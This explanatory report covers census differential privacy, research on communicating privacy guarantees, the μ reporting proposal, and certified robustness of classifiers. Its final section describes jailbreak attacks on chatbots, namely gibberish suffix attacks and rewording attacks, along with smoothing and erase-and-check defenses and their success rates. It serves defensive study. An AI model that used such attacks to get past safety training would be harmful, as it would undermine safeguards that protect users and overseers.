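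Abowd goes further and says that the Center wants unprotected citizenship data for each block to find out who the noncitizens are. The Center's complaint about the "status of individuals" makes this plausible, but it is evidence of what one think tank wants, not of why the Commerce Secretary signed the order. The ban alone would not produce such data. Federal law still forbids the Bureau from identifying anyone, so without noise it would have to publish citizenship figures only for larger areas or not publish them. If the Bureau did publish exact citizenship counts for single blocks, that would be strong evidence for Abowd's view. The claim that noise had moved House seats was false, and people kept making it after the Bureau decided to publish exact state totals.

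No choice of ε would have prevented this ban. The larger privacy budget and better software improved accuracy, but they could not satisfy people who objected to any deliberate error or who wanted the protection removed. The settings also depended on the authority of a committee inside the Bureau, and the Commerce Secretary outranks that committee.

The order could be reversed in the same way. Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has written a letter questioning its technical basis and the lack of consultation, but the letter does not suspend the order. A new administration could revoke it after taking office in January 2029. By then, the Bureau would have made its main decisions on protecting the 2030 data, and census day would be about 14 months away.

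## How privacy guarantees were explained, and what people understood

The Census Bureau aimed most of its explanations at people who use its statistics, but the people who supply the data need to know what could happen to them if they answer. Regulators and engineers, who can read a formula, have to compare one system's guarantee with another's. Researchers have tested explanations on several thousand members of the public and proposed new ways of reporting a guarantee to experts and on the public record.

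### What people thought the noise would do

Most people who come across differential privacy see only a sentence or two about it. In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 such descriptions from industry, the press and academic work, sorted them into six types, and wrote a typical example of each. One example called the method the gold standard, one said that it adds statistical noise, one named Apple and Uber as users, and one said that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset".

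Most of the originals left out whether the system was central or local, although this usually determines whether hackers, police with a court order or partner companies could get the true records or only noisy ones.

The researchers asked 1,208 Americans to imagine sharing their salary with a pay-transparency group or their medical history with a research charity. Each person saw one of the six descriptions, or none, and then judged who might learn their information. The "almost no risk" description multiplied the odds of believing that hackers could not get the information by 2.6, and the odds of believing that police with a court order could not get it by 1.9. Both beliefs are correct for a local system but wrong for a typical central one. Just naming Apple and Uber multiplied the odds of believing that hackers could not get the information by almost 1.9.

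Cummings and colleagues also asked another 1,216 people which leaks they would want to understand before sharing anything. About 60% chose onward sharing with other organisations, 55% chose access by the organisation running the project, and 52% chose hacking. Only 41% chose leaks through published charts, the only leak on the list that a central system prevents. Among people worried about hacking, the odds of sharing were about three times as high for those told there was no risk of it as for those told the risk was high. Assurances about charts had no detectable effect on sharing.

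None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share their data. The researchers suspect that the descriptions didn't address the concerns of the people reading them. For example, someone worried that their data would be passed on might read a description that only reassured them about hackers.

Earlier experiments found that describing differential privacy could increase sharing. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of 14 facts they would give a health app. Half of the facts were sensitive, such as drug use or income. In the first experiment, which included 465 people in the analysis, those who read about differential privacy agreed to send more of the sensitive facts to the app's server than those who read only about the benefits of sharing.

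But that analysis excluded about a quarter of the people who saw a description, because they failed a question about it even after a second chance to read it. Cummings and colleagues showed each description once and kept all participants. Descriptions may persuade people who understand them, but an app is unlikely to test its users' understanding and give them a second chance to read the description.

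Even the people who passed the quiz did not recognise the stronger protection. They chose to send 54% of the facts to the server under the central model and 50% under the local model, although the local model protects them from the company as well. In another experiment, with 468 people, Xiong and colleagues rewrote the descriptions to say whether people's information could leak if someone broke into the company's database. Participants then chose to send more under the local model, at 59% or 60% for its two versions, than under the central model, at 53%.

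A further 540 people answered five questions with the description still on the screen. Some saw a definition, some saw the consequences for privacy, and others saw a new version that followed the data from the phone to each company and mentioned the loss of accuracy. Each cell below gives the share of correct answers for the central model, then for the local model.

| Question | Definition | Consequences | Path of the data |
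|---|---|---|---|
| What attackers could learn | 19% / 26% | 87% / 77% | 51% / 78% |
| What the app's employees could learn | 28% / 27% | 41% / 40% | 48% / 76% |
| What outside companies could learn | 52% / 32% | 52% / 51% | 59% / 76% |
| What the app's company loses in accuracy | 27% / 22% | 14% / 20% | 49% / 55% |
| How useful the data is to outside companies | 56% / 60% | 81% / 57% | 90% / 84% |

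People mostly learned what a description told them outright. Most readers of the consequences version, which mentioned a break-in, got the question about attackers right, but well under half could work out what an employee would see. People also overestimated how much they had understood. In a separate experiment with 278 people, only 13% rated their description as hard to follow, and the word they most often marked as difficult was "noise". *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023) concludes that an explanation should state the implications explicitly and concretely.

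### Explaining ε by odds

All of those descriptions left out ε, so they would have read the same for a strong guarantee and a nearly worthless one. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, tested ways to include it. They asked 963 Americans to imagine a staff survey with one question, whether employees feel supported by their manager. The respondent wants to answer no, but the manager may retaliate. The manager knows that everyone else will answer yes and thinks there is a 50% chance that this employee will answer no. The company adds Laplace noise to the number of "no" answers and sends the manager the result. At ε = 0.5, an odds-based explanation would read roughly as follows.

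> Your company could send your manager many different versions of this report, and will pick one at random. If you skip the survey, 39 out of 100 versions would make your manager think you answered no. If you take part and answer no, 61 out of 100 would.

The true number of "no" answers is 0 if the employee doesn't take part and 1 if the employee answers no. The manager's best rule is to assume the employee answered no if the published figure is above one half. An employee who answered no goes undetected only if the noise pushes the figure below one half, which happens with probability ½ × e^(−ε/2), or 39% at ε = 0.5. The two numbers in the explanation become 48 and 52 at ε = 0.1, 18 and 82 at ε = 2, and 7 and 93 at ε = 4.

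Some respondents saw this text, some saw it with a picture of 100 small reports, and some saw five sample reports for each choice instead of odds. Two true-or-false questions then tested whether they understood how answering would change the manager's view. The odds of a better score were 4.7 times as high with the text as with the sample reports, and 7.6 times as high with the text and picture. Another group read a description without ε, adapted from Xiong and colleagues. Compared with that group, people who saw either odds version were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide, but they did not feel they understood the protection any better.

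Respondents were less willing to share their data when ε was higher, as they should have been. Each increase of 1 in ε cut the odds of sharing by about 19%. But the sample reports led the most people to share, even though people understood them worst, so a company that chose its privacy notice by counting sign-ups would have chosen the most confusing one. Compared with the description without ε, the sample reports nearly quadrupled the odds of sharing, while the odds versions about doubled them.

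The odds also depend heavily on what the manager believes beforehand. Suppose the manager starts out only 1% sure that the employee will answer no. At ε = 4, the most damaging report would raise that suspicion to 36%. A manager who believes whichever answer is more likely would never conclude that the employee said no, so the explanation would read "0 out of 100" for both choices, even though the suspicion could rise 36-fold. Nanayakkara and colleagues show how to adjust the figures for other starting beliefs, but an organisation that adjusts them also needs to say how far a suspicion could rise.

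### Why ε and δ can mislead experts

The odds formula fails for a figure such as the Census Bureau's ε of 19.61 because it assumes a single count with Laplace noise. The Bureau added Gaussian noise to many tables and reported ε together with a δ. Applied to the Bureau's ε, the formula would imply that the published figure exposes a person more than 99.99% of the time. An expert who knows only the system's ε and δ can make much the same mistake.

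A value of ε limits how far a release can change an observer's odds, but it does not specify how often a change that large will occur. In an example similar to one in Kifer and colleagues, a phone reports the same yes-or-no fact twice, at ε = 1 each time, for a total of 2. Both reports are true 53% of the time, which multiplies the observer's odds on the truth by the full e², or 7.4. In 39% of cases, one report is true and the other false, so they cancel out. In the remaining 7%, both are false, and the observer moves towards the wrong answer. The worst case is also the most common in this example, whereas with the Bureau's noise, a loss as large as the stated ε is extremely rare.

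The same bell-curve noise has a larger ε at a smaller δ, as the Bureau's figure showed, so comparing systems by ε alone can rank them in the wrong order. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, compare a system with ε = 6 at a δ of 0.00001 and one with ε = 8 at a δ of 0.000000001. The system with ε = 8 gives slightly more protection, because at a δ of 0.00001 its ε would be about 5.7. Organisations usually choose δ according to the size of their dataset, so many published values of ε are not comparable.

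A second problem is that very different systems can satisfy the same values of ε and δ. *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, Kulynych's plain-language account of the proposal, gives the example of bell-curve noise with ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001. An attacker tries to learn whether someone's record is in the data and accepts false alarms 12% of the time. A reader who knows only ε and δ has to allow for the worst system that satisfies them, in which this attacker could detect 88% of true cases. With bell-curve noise, the limit is about 25%.

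For a trained model, ε and δ alone can overstate the risk even more. For an image classifier with ε = 8, Gomez and colleagues calculate that an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms could detect at most 61% of true cases. The limit calculated from ε and δ alone is more than 99.9%.

One proposal is to report a single number, μ (mu), from a version of the theory called Gaussian differential privacy. The number is defined using two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose centres are μ apart. Someone draws a number from one of the curves, and an attacker has to say which curve it came from. A system has a guarantee of μ if telling whether a person's data is included is at least as hard as this. At μ = 0 the curves coincide and the attacker can only guess. Larger values of μ mean weaker protection. This guarantee does not use δ.

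An attacker who accepts false alarms at a rate α can achieve a detection rate of at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| μ | ε at a δ of 0.00001 | Most true cases detected, at 1% false alarms | Most true cases detected, at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 22% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 76% |
| 2.702 (2020 census) | 14.6 | 65% | 92% |

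Gomez and colleagues calculated the census figure from the budget allocation that the Bureau released in August 2022. For bell-curve noise, μ is the square root of 2ρ, so the 2021 redistricting file's ρ of 2.63 would give about 2.3. The census figure is higher, so it probably covers a different set of tables, and readers need to know which tables before comparing it with other figures.

Adding up losses is also simple. The squares of the μ values add, so two releases at μ = 1 come to 1.41 together.

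The new number, μ, does not suit every system. It fits bell-curve noise and most model training, but it describes the yes-or-no method from the local model badly. At ε = 1, an attacker against that method who accepts 1% false alarms can detect at most 2.7% of true cases, but the smallest valid μ, 1.23, would put that limit at 14%. A system with a tiny chance of publishing someone's record in full has no finite μ, although it can have a respectable ε and δ. For systems that μ does not fit, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of detection rates, or the most precise guarantee available, alongside ε.

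They think μ would suit regulators who set limits, because a regulator could calculate any attack rate from it. The mathematics seems right, but they didn't test the idea with regulators. A newcomer would understand μ = 1 no better than ε = 4, so a regulator would probably need to see the detection rates too.

### Guidelines, a label and a registry

NIST's guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, are for people who have to evaluate an organisation's privacy claims. They arrange the things to check in a pyramid. The top level covers ε and the unit of protection, the middle covers problems that can undermine the guarantee, such as faulty software, and the bottom covers how the organisation collects and secures the original data. Each level depends on those below it, so a small ε protects little if anyone can copy the original records.

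Two other projects have tried to turn this kind of advice into a form that organisations could fill in. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 specialists about a privacy label modelled on food nutrition labels. The specialists came from universities, companies and teams that had worked on US government systems.

The specialists agreed that the label should state ε, δ and the unit of protection. Seven of the 12 said that people often overlook the unit. One wanted it on the label because a company that claims to protect users may really protect devices. They also wanted the label to say whether the system is central or local, which most of the 76 public descriptions had left out.

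Ten of the 12 specialists favoured a short summary for everyone, with technical details underneath. Some suggested grades like those on energy labels, but these would need agreed thresholds, which the specialists did not have. Five thought an ε of 4 or less was ideal or common, one said that above 10 there was "basically no privacy", and another would accept 20 for complicated data.

Their advice on δ differed even more. One suggested 1/√n for a dataset of n people. For a dataset of 300 million people, that would allow a system to publish about 17,000 people's records in full. Another suggested 1/(n × log n), which would bring the expected number of people exposed this way below one. A label would show which δ was chosen, but somebody would still have to recognize a bad choice.

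Several specialists worried that displaying ε prominently would lead people to compare values that are not comparable. Dibia and colleagues also mention a data release whose publishers stated the unit unclearly. As a result, researchers in the field thought the guarantee was weaker than it was until the publishers corrected them.

Unlike a label, which describes one system, a registry lets readers compare many. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* describes a prototype with 21 real deployments. Another survey had counted at least 42 by then. The start-up Oblivious launched a related version in September 2025, along with a proposal that NIST host it. Organisations can choose among tiers of disclosure, each of which includes the ones before it.

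| Tier | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Name, organisation, description, intended use, year, region and sector |
| 2 | ε and any other measures of loss, version of differential privacy, unit of protection, central or local model, one release or many, fixed or changing data, whether analysts can send their own queries |
| 3 | Exact definition of the unit, figures published without noise, whom people have to trust and why, when the budget renews and whether it has a total limit, how losses add up, processing after the noise |

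The tiers make the registry easy to join, but the lower two allow important omissions. A company could publish a Tier 1 entry without revealing ε, so readers couldn't tell how strong its protection was. At Tier 2, Apple could have reported its daily ε without mentioning that it set no limit on the total over time, and the Census Bureau could have left out its exact counts. Those facts were among the most important about the two systems, and only Tier 3 requires them.

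The researchers showed the prototype to 16 people who work with differential privacy. The participants were enthusiastic, and some thought it could help them explain the method to legal teams. When planning an imaginary deployment, they based their choices on similar entries, although they disagreed about what made an entry similar. Israel's birth registry also took its ceiling of 10 from earlier releases. A registry like the prototype could make this practice more common unless its entries also explain why each organisation chose its ε, which the form has a field for.

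The participants expected that the effort of writing up a system and the risk of making its design public would deter organisations. They also thought that somebody would have to check the quality of entries. The fear of disclosure is reasonable, since critics attacked Apple once researchers had worked out its daily ε, and criticised the Census Bureau for its ε of 19.61. Organisations that published nothing gave critics less to attack. Voluntary disclosure therefore exposes the organisations that disclose to more criticism, and neither better explanations nor a well-designed form changes that.

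### What a reader needs in order to judge a guarantee

The surveys and interviews led to similar conclusions about what a privacy statement has to include. It has to explain who can still see the original data, because people most often wanted to understand leaks through onward sharing, access by the organisation itself and hacking. It also has to explain what the guarantee covers and for how long, and give the strength of the protection as a change in the chance of something the reader cares about, along with the assumptions behind the figure. The specialists would add ε, δ and the method for readers who want to check the calculation.

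Comparing taking part with staying out of the data can itself cause confusion. Cummings and Sarathy (2024), in *Centering Policy and Practice*, note that differential privacy limits only the extra risk from taking part, while many people care about their total risk, including what others could infer about them anyway. Stating the odds helps because it gives the chance of a bad outcome for both choices. In the staff survey, someone who stays out still has a 39 in 100 chance of coming under suspicion.

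Wikimedia's page-view counts can show what a fuller statement might look like. The noise protects people from readers of the published counts, but not from anyone who gets into the records on Wikimedia's servers of which pages a device requests. Suppose a reader of the counts already knows about all other traffic, and thinks one device's reading on a certain day is equally likely to be included or not. With Wikimedia's daily noise, at most about 53 out of 100 possible versions of the counts would lead that reader to conclude that the device's reading was included if it was, and about 47 out of 100 would lead to the same conclusion if it was not.

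If the question is whether somebody did the same reading every day for a year, those figures become 95 and 5. A notice that gave only the daily figures would be accurate but would mislead someone who reads regularly.

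## How the same mathematics certifies a model against altered inputs

The noise in Wikimedia's page-view counts limits what a reader can infer about one device. The same inequality can limit how far an attacker can shift a model's answer, after one substitution. In a privacy guarantee, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one person. In a certificate, they are two inputs to a model that differ by an alteration, such as a few changed pixels or tokens. The randomized computation M becomes "add noise to the input, then run the model", and the inequality stays as it was:

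Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Each answer is now almost as likely without the attacker's alteration as with it. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) shows that the definitions of differential privacy and robustness are equivalent when both use the same measure of distance between two sets of outputs.

Someone still has to decide which alterations the guarantee covers, just as an agency has to choose its unit of protection. A guarantee against changes to any five pixels does not cover a slight dimming of the whole picture, which changes every pixel.

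### From bounded probabilities to an unchanged answer

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, first made this connection and used it to build an image classifier called PixelDP. In their example of an attack, a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign. They treat the picture as a database and each pixel as a row.

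The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1. PixelDP runs it on many noisy copies of the picture, averages each label's scores and picks the label with the highest average. If the classifier instead names one label per copy, a label's average score is the fraction of copies that received that label. The leading label's average is pA, and the runner-up's is pB. The proof that the leading label keeps the highest average has four steps.

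1. The inequality holds for any set of outputs, so it holds for the event "the stop-sign score is above t", whatever t is.
2. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of Pr[score > t] as t runs from 0 to 1. Because the inequality holds at every t, it also holds for the area. A label's average on x is therefore at most e^ε times its average on x′, plus δ.
3. For the leading label, this means an average of at least (pA − δ)/e^ε after the alteration. With x and x′ swapped, it means that no rival can rise above e^ε × pB + δ.
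4. If the leader's lowest possible average is above the rivals' highest, the answer cannot change. That is true whenever pA > e^(2ε) × pB + (1 + e^ε) × δ.

Suppose the averages are 80% for "stop" and 15% for "yield", with δ = 0. At ε = 0.5, an alteration can lower "stop" no further than 49% and raise "yield" no higher than 25%, so the picture gets a certificate. At ε = 1, the limits are 29% and 41%, so "yield" could overtake "stop" and the picture gets no certificate. The certificate is lost once ε reaches 0.84.

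ε depends on both the noise and the size of the alteration. With Laplace noise of scale b on every pixel, an alteration whose pixel changes add up to r has ε = r/b, so this picture is certified for alterations up to r = 0.84b. Doubling the alteration doubles ε, just as each extra latte loosened the coffee stand's guarantee.

The allowance δ is less worrying here than in a data release, because it only increases the lead that the top label must have. The proof itself cannot fail, but the system can only estimate the averages by sampling, and those estimates can be wrong.

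As with the Census Bureau's post-processing, computation after the noise is added cannot weaken the guarantee, so nobody has to analyse the rest of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise in a small separate network in front of Inception, a large image classifier from Google. They produced the first certificates for a classifier of that size, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 8.5 percentage points.

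### A larger radius from the same noise

PixelDP's formula gives small radii for Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind, because a single pair of ε and δ describes that noise badly, as it did for the 2020 census. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit. They measure an alteration by its distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the majority answer cannot change within the radius

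R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, takes a share and returns the point on a standard bell curve with that share below it. Cohen and colleagues introduced the name "randomized smoothing" because their proof no longer involved differential privacy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, returned to differential privacy and derived the same radius from μ, the number Gomez and colleagues want organisations to report in place of ε and δ.

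The derivation starts with an attacker who changes a picture by a distance r. Noisy copies of the original and altered pictures form two bell curves of width σ, with centres r apart. In units of σ, the distance between the centres is μ = r/σ.

The limit on an attacker's detection rate, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ) at a false-alarm rate of α, applies to any yes-or-no question about the output, including "Did the model answer B?" On the original picture the answer is yes with probability pB, which takes the place of the false-alarm rate. On the altered picture, the probability of a yes is at most

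Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + μ).

The question "Did the model answer anything other than A?" gives the other half. On the original picture the answer is yes with probability 1 − pA. Applying the limit and using the symmetry of the bell curve, A's share on the altered picture is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − μ).

A is still more likely than B if Φ⁻¹(pA) − μ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + μ, or equivalently μ < (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/2. Substituting μ = r/σ and multiplying by σ gives the radius, σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/2.

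No one can prove a radius larger than R from pA and pB alone, though a real network may well withstand larger alterations. For any alteration larger than R, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier that has the same pA and pB on the original picture but gives a different majority answer on the altered one. This classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary perpendicular to the alteration.

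The table compares three proofs applied to the same noise and the same votes, with only two possible answers. Li and colleagues published the middle proof in 2018, using another measure from privacy research. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) restates that proof's formula.

| Proof | Radius at σ = 0.5, pA = 90% | Radius at σ = 1, pA = 70% |
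|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.52 |

The model in the first column is equally robust in all three rows, but better mathematics more than tripled the radius its operator could certify.

### Why more noise can certify less

Each column of that table has a different noise level. When there are only two possible answers, pB is 1 − pA and the radius simplifies to σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). At σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker limited to that radius could change one pixel by 64% of its range, or 100 pixels by 6.4% each.

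Doubling the noise would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to recognise, so pA falls. If it drops to 0.7, the radius is 1 × 0.52 = 0.52, smaller than before. The extra noise increases the radius only if pA stays above 0.74.

Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. They trained a separate classifier for each noise level and tested it on 500 pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier labeled correctly with a certificate reaching the stated distance.

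| Noise level σ | No alteration | Distance 0.5 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The best noise level depends on the size of the attack. An operator who worries only about distances up to 0.5 should choose the lowest σ in the table. An operator who needs a certificate at distance 2 has to use the highest σ, at which the classifier gets more than half of unaltered pictures wrong.

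The zeros come from sampling. The researchers ran each classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the researchers can conclude only that pA is at least 99.993%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at the lowest noise level. An operator who runs only 100 copies can certify a radius of no more than 1.5σ.

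### Hiding tokens instead of adding noise

Gaussian noise has no direct meaning for text, because a language model reads a prompt as a series of tokens whose numbers are only labels. Adding 3 to the label of "bottle" gives an unrelated word. A token can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can, so the natural measure of an alteration is the number of tokens the attacker changes.

One solution is to hide most of the input at random. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) developed this method for images, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to prompts. For each copy of a prompt with N tokens, the system picks k positions at random, shows the model only the tokens at those positions, and records the model's answer.

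Suppose an attacker replaces r of the N tokens. A copy is free of the attacker's influence if all k visible positions come from the N − r that the attacker left alone. Writing C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k positions from N, the chance of this is

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

This ρ is a probability and has nothing to do with the ρ that measured the Census Bureau's budget.

Suppose the system runs on the original and altered prompts with the same random choice of positions. With probability ρ, the model receives the same tokens both times and so has the same chance of giving each answer. In the worst case, the remaining 1 − ρ of copies all switch from A to B, so A's share on the altered prompt is at least pA − (1 − ρ).

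If there are only two answers, such as "harmful" and "harmless", A keeps its majority when that share is above one half. The condition is pA − 1 + ρ > 1/2, or

pA > 3/2 − ρ.

Since pA cannot exceed 1, a certificate is possible only if ρ is greater than 1/2. For a single altered token, ρ is 1 − k/N, the chance that the token is hidden. This equals 1/2 when half the tokens are kept, and ρ falls further if more tokens are kept or altered. So a system that keeps half the tokens or more cannot certify any answer, even if the model gives the same answer for every copy.

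No proof that uses only pA can avoid this result, because a model might answer B whenever it sees one particular token. An attacker who inserts that token would control the vote of every copy that shows it, or half the votes if the system keeps half the tokens.

The table gives the majority needed for a prompt of 100 tokens.

| Tokens kept | For 1 altered token | For 3 | For 5 | Most altered tokens a certificate can cover |
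|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None possible | None possible | None possible | 0 |
| 25 | 75% | None possible | None possible | 2 |
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| 5 | 55% | 64% | 73% | 12 |

Hiding more tokens lowers the required majority but leaves the model with less text from which to reach it. Levine and Feizi kept only 45 of the 784 pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, and their system still classified about 97% of the pictures correctly, with a median certificate of eight changed pixels. When they kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to 32%. These results may not carry over to prompts, because neighbouring pixels often repeat one another, whereas hiding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

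In privacy terms, hiding a fraction ρ of the tokens gives a guarantee with ε = 0 and δ = 1 − ρ. This closely resembles NIST's example of publishing one random person's record in full. Showing 10 tokens out of 100 gives a δ of 0.1 for each altered token. That δ could expose a tenth of the population in a data release, but in a vote, an attacker who alters one token gains at most a tenth of the votes, which isn't enough to overturn a large majority.

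The same reasoning works for other kinds of noise, provided the operator knows how likely every noisy copy is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, treat it as a packing problem in which they look for the hypothetical model that has the observed pA on the original prompt but gives answer A as rarely as possible on the altered one. Such a model gives answer A only on the copies that the alteration makes rarest. With Gaussian noise, this model has the flat boundary from Cohen and colleagues' proof. With hidden tokens, it switches to B whenever an altered token is visible.

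Chen and colleagues applied this method to noise that replaces tokens with random ones. They certified a safety detector built on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 altered tokens per prompt.

### Where the two guarantees differ

Differential privacy guarantees and robustness certificates both cover the worst case. A certificate holds for every alteration within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet. Neither proof depends on how the model works, but both depend on the exact distribution of the noise, so a fault in the software that draws the noise can invalidate either guarantee.

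Composition also applies when a system bases one decision on several noisy copies of the same input. Lyu and colleagues built an image classifier that uses one noisy copy of the image to find the important region, then a second noisy copy of that region. The squares of the two μ values add, as they do for two data releases. Two copies with σ = 1 together have the same μ as one copy with σ = 0.71. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines a guarantee about altered training data with one about altered inputs to cover an attacker who tampers with both.

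Averaging repeated noisy counts weakens privacy, but a smoothing system can average 100,000 noisy answers without losing any protection. Its certificate limits how far an alteration to the input can move the underlying share of votes, which doesn't require keeping the input secret. Extra noisy copies take more computing time and only make the estimate of that share more precise.

The guarantees also differ in scope. An agency can announce one ε for everybody in a dataset before it looks at their records, whereas a certificate depends on the model's votes on a particular input. In a system that keeps 10 of 100 tokens, a prompt with a 95% majority gets a certificate for five altered tokens, while one with a 55% majority gets none. The operator can publish the share of test prompts that reach a given radius, as Cohen and colleagues did for images, but this does not guarantee that the next prompt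 will reach it.

Finally, as Zheng and colleagues point out, a certificate guarantees only that the altered and unaltered inputs get the same majority answer, not that the answer is right. If a safeguard wrongly classifies a harmful prompt as harmless in 95% of copies, that wrong answer gets a certificate. A safeguard that blocks every request would have an unlimited radius, because its output does not depend on the input.

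## What noise buys and costs in language model defenses

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts that get past the training. In a suffix attack, a computer searches for a string of gibberish that makes the chatbot comply when added to the end of a request. In a rewording attack, a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary English until the chatbot answers. Random noise breaks most suffix attacks, but it works less well against rewording and makes the chatbot worse at ordinary tasks.

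### SmoothLLM and the assumption beneath its certificate

SmoothLLM, an early defense, relies on the fact that gibberish suffixes break easily. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that changing 10% of the characters in a suffix could cut its success rate to below 1%, from 98% on the open model Vicuna and 51% on Meta's Llama 2.

SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt and randomly changes a share of the characters in each. It disturbs the whole prompt because an attack suffix could begin anywhere, or there may be none. The model answers every copy, and a judge program labels each answer harmful or harmless. The user gets one of the harmful answers if they are more than half of the total, and otherwise gets one of the harmless ones, which for an attack is usually a refusal. With eight or more copies and randomly replaced characters, suffix attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time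 on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With two copies and 10% of characters replaced, they succeeded 14% of the time on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker needs about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while the defense typically needs no more than 20 to resist it. This comparison makes the defense look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a suffix on many requests, while the operator must run extra copies of every prompt, including harmless ones.

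The certificate assumes that a suffix always fails if at least k of its characters change and always works otherwise. Under this assumption, the chance that one noisy copy breaks the attack can be calculated by counting. On Llama 2, the average attack prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. At a noise level of 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters per copy, and about nine of those fall in the suffix. If k is 5, enough suffix characters change to break the attack in 99% of copies. The table extends this calculation to other cases, with replacements drawn from 100 possible characters.

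| Changes needed to break the attack (k) | 5% noise, one copy | 5% noise, vote of ten | 10% noise, one copy | 10% noise, vote of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 50% | 62% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1% | under 0.1% | 78% | 99% |

At 5% noise, the chance of stopping the attack drops from near certainty to almost nothing as k rises from 2 to 8. Voting strengthens a defense that is already strong but weakens one that is weak. An operator can estimate k for known suffixes but not for new ones. Real suffixes also do not fail at a sharp threshold, and a later version of the certificate allows each attack some chance of surviving.

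The certificates for noisy images and hidden tokens use only the measured votes and the known distribution of the noise, so they need no assumption about how the attack behaves. SmoothLLM's result does need such an assumption, and it gives no certified radius. It does not cover rewording attacks, because they have no suffix.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, avoid the assumption by erasing tokens systematically instead of adding noise. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, their erase-and-check method removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and the 20 shortened versions, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One version must be the original request without its suffix, so the attack fails whenever the filter would have caught the plain request.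 With Llama 2 as the filter, this guarantee covered 92% of harmful requests, and 97% of harmless prompts still got through. If the attacker can scatter the extra tokens, covering just three of them anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes more than 166,000 checks. The guarantee covers only added tokens, not rewordings of the request.

### How much accuracy noise costs, and how much repair recovers

Noise added to disrupt an attack can also make harmless questions harder to understand. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, measured this effect on 541 instructions with specific requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. The SmoothLLM defense cut Vicuna's accuracy from 38.1% to 19.8% and OpenAI's GPT-3.5's from 63.2% to 44.0%.

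Their own defense, Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, repairs each noisy copy before passing it to the model. In the standard setting, it makes ten copies and changes random characters or words in each. It then applies one of seven repairs to each copy, such as correcting the spelling, replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the whole text. A small neural network can choose the repair. Its training rewards choices that lead the model to refuse attacks and answer harmless prompts well. The model answers the repaired copies, a judge sorts the answers into acceptances and refusals, and the majority decides, with a tie counting as a refusal.

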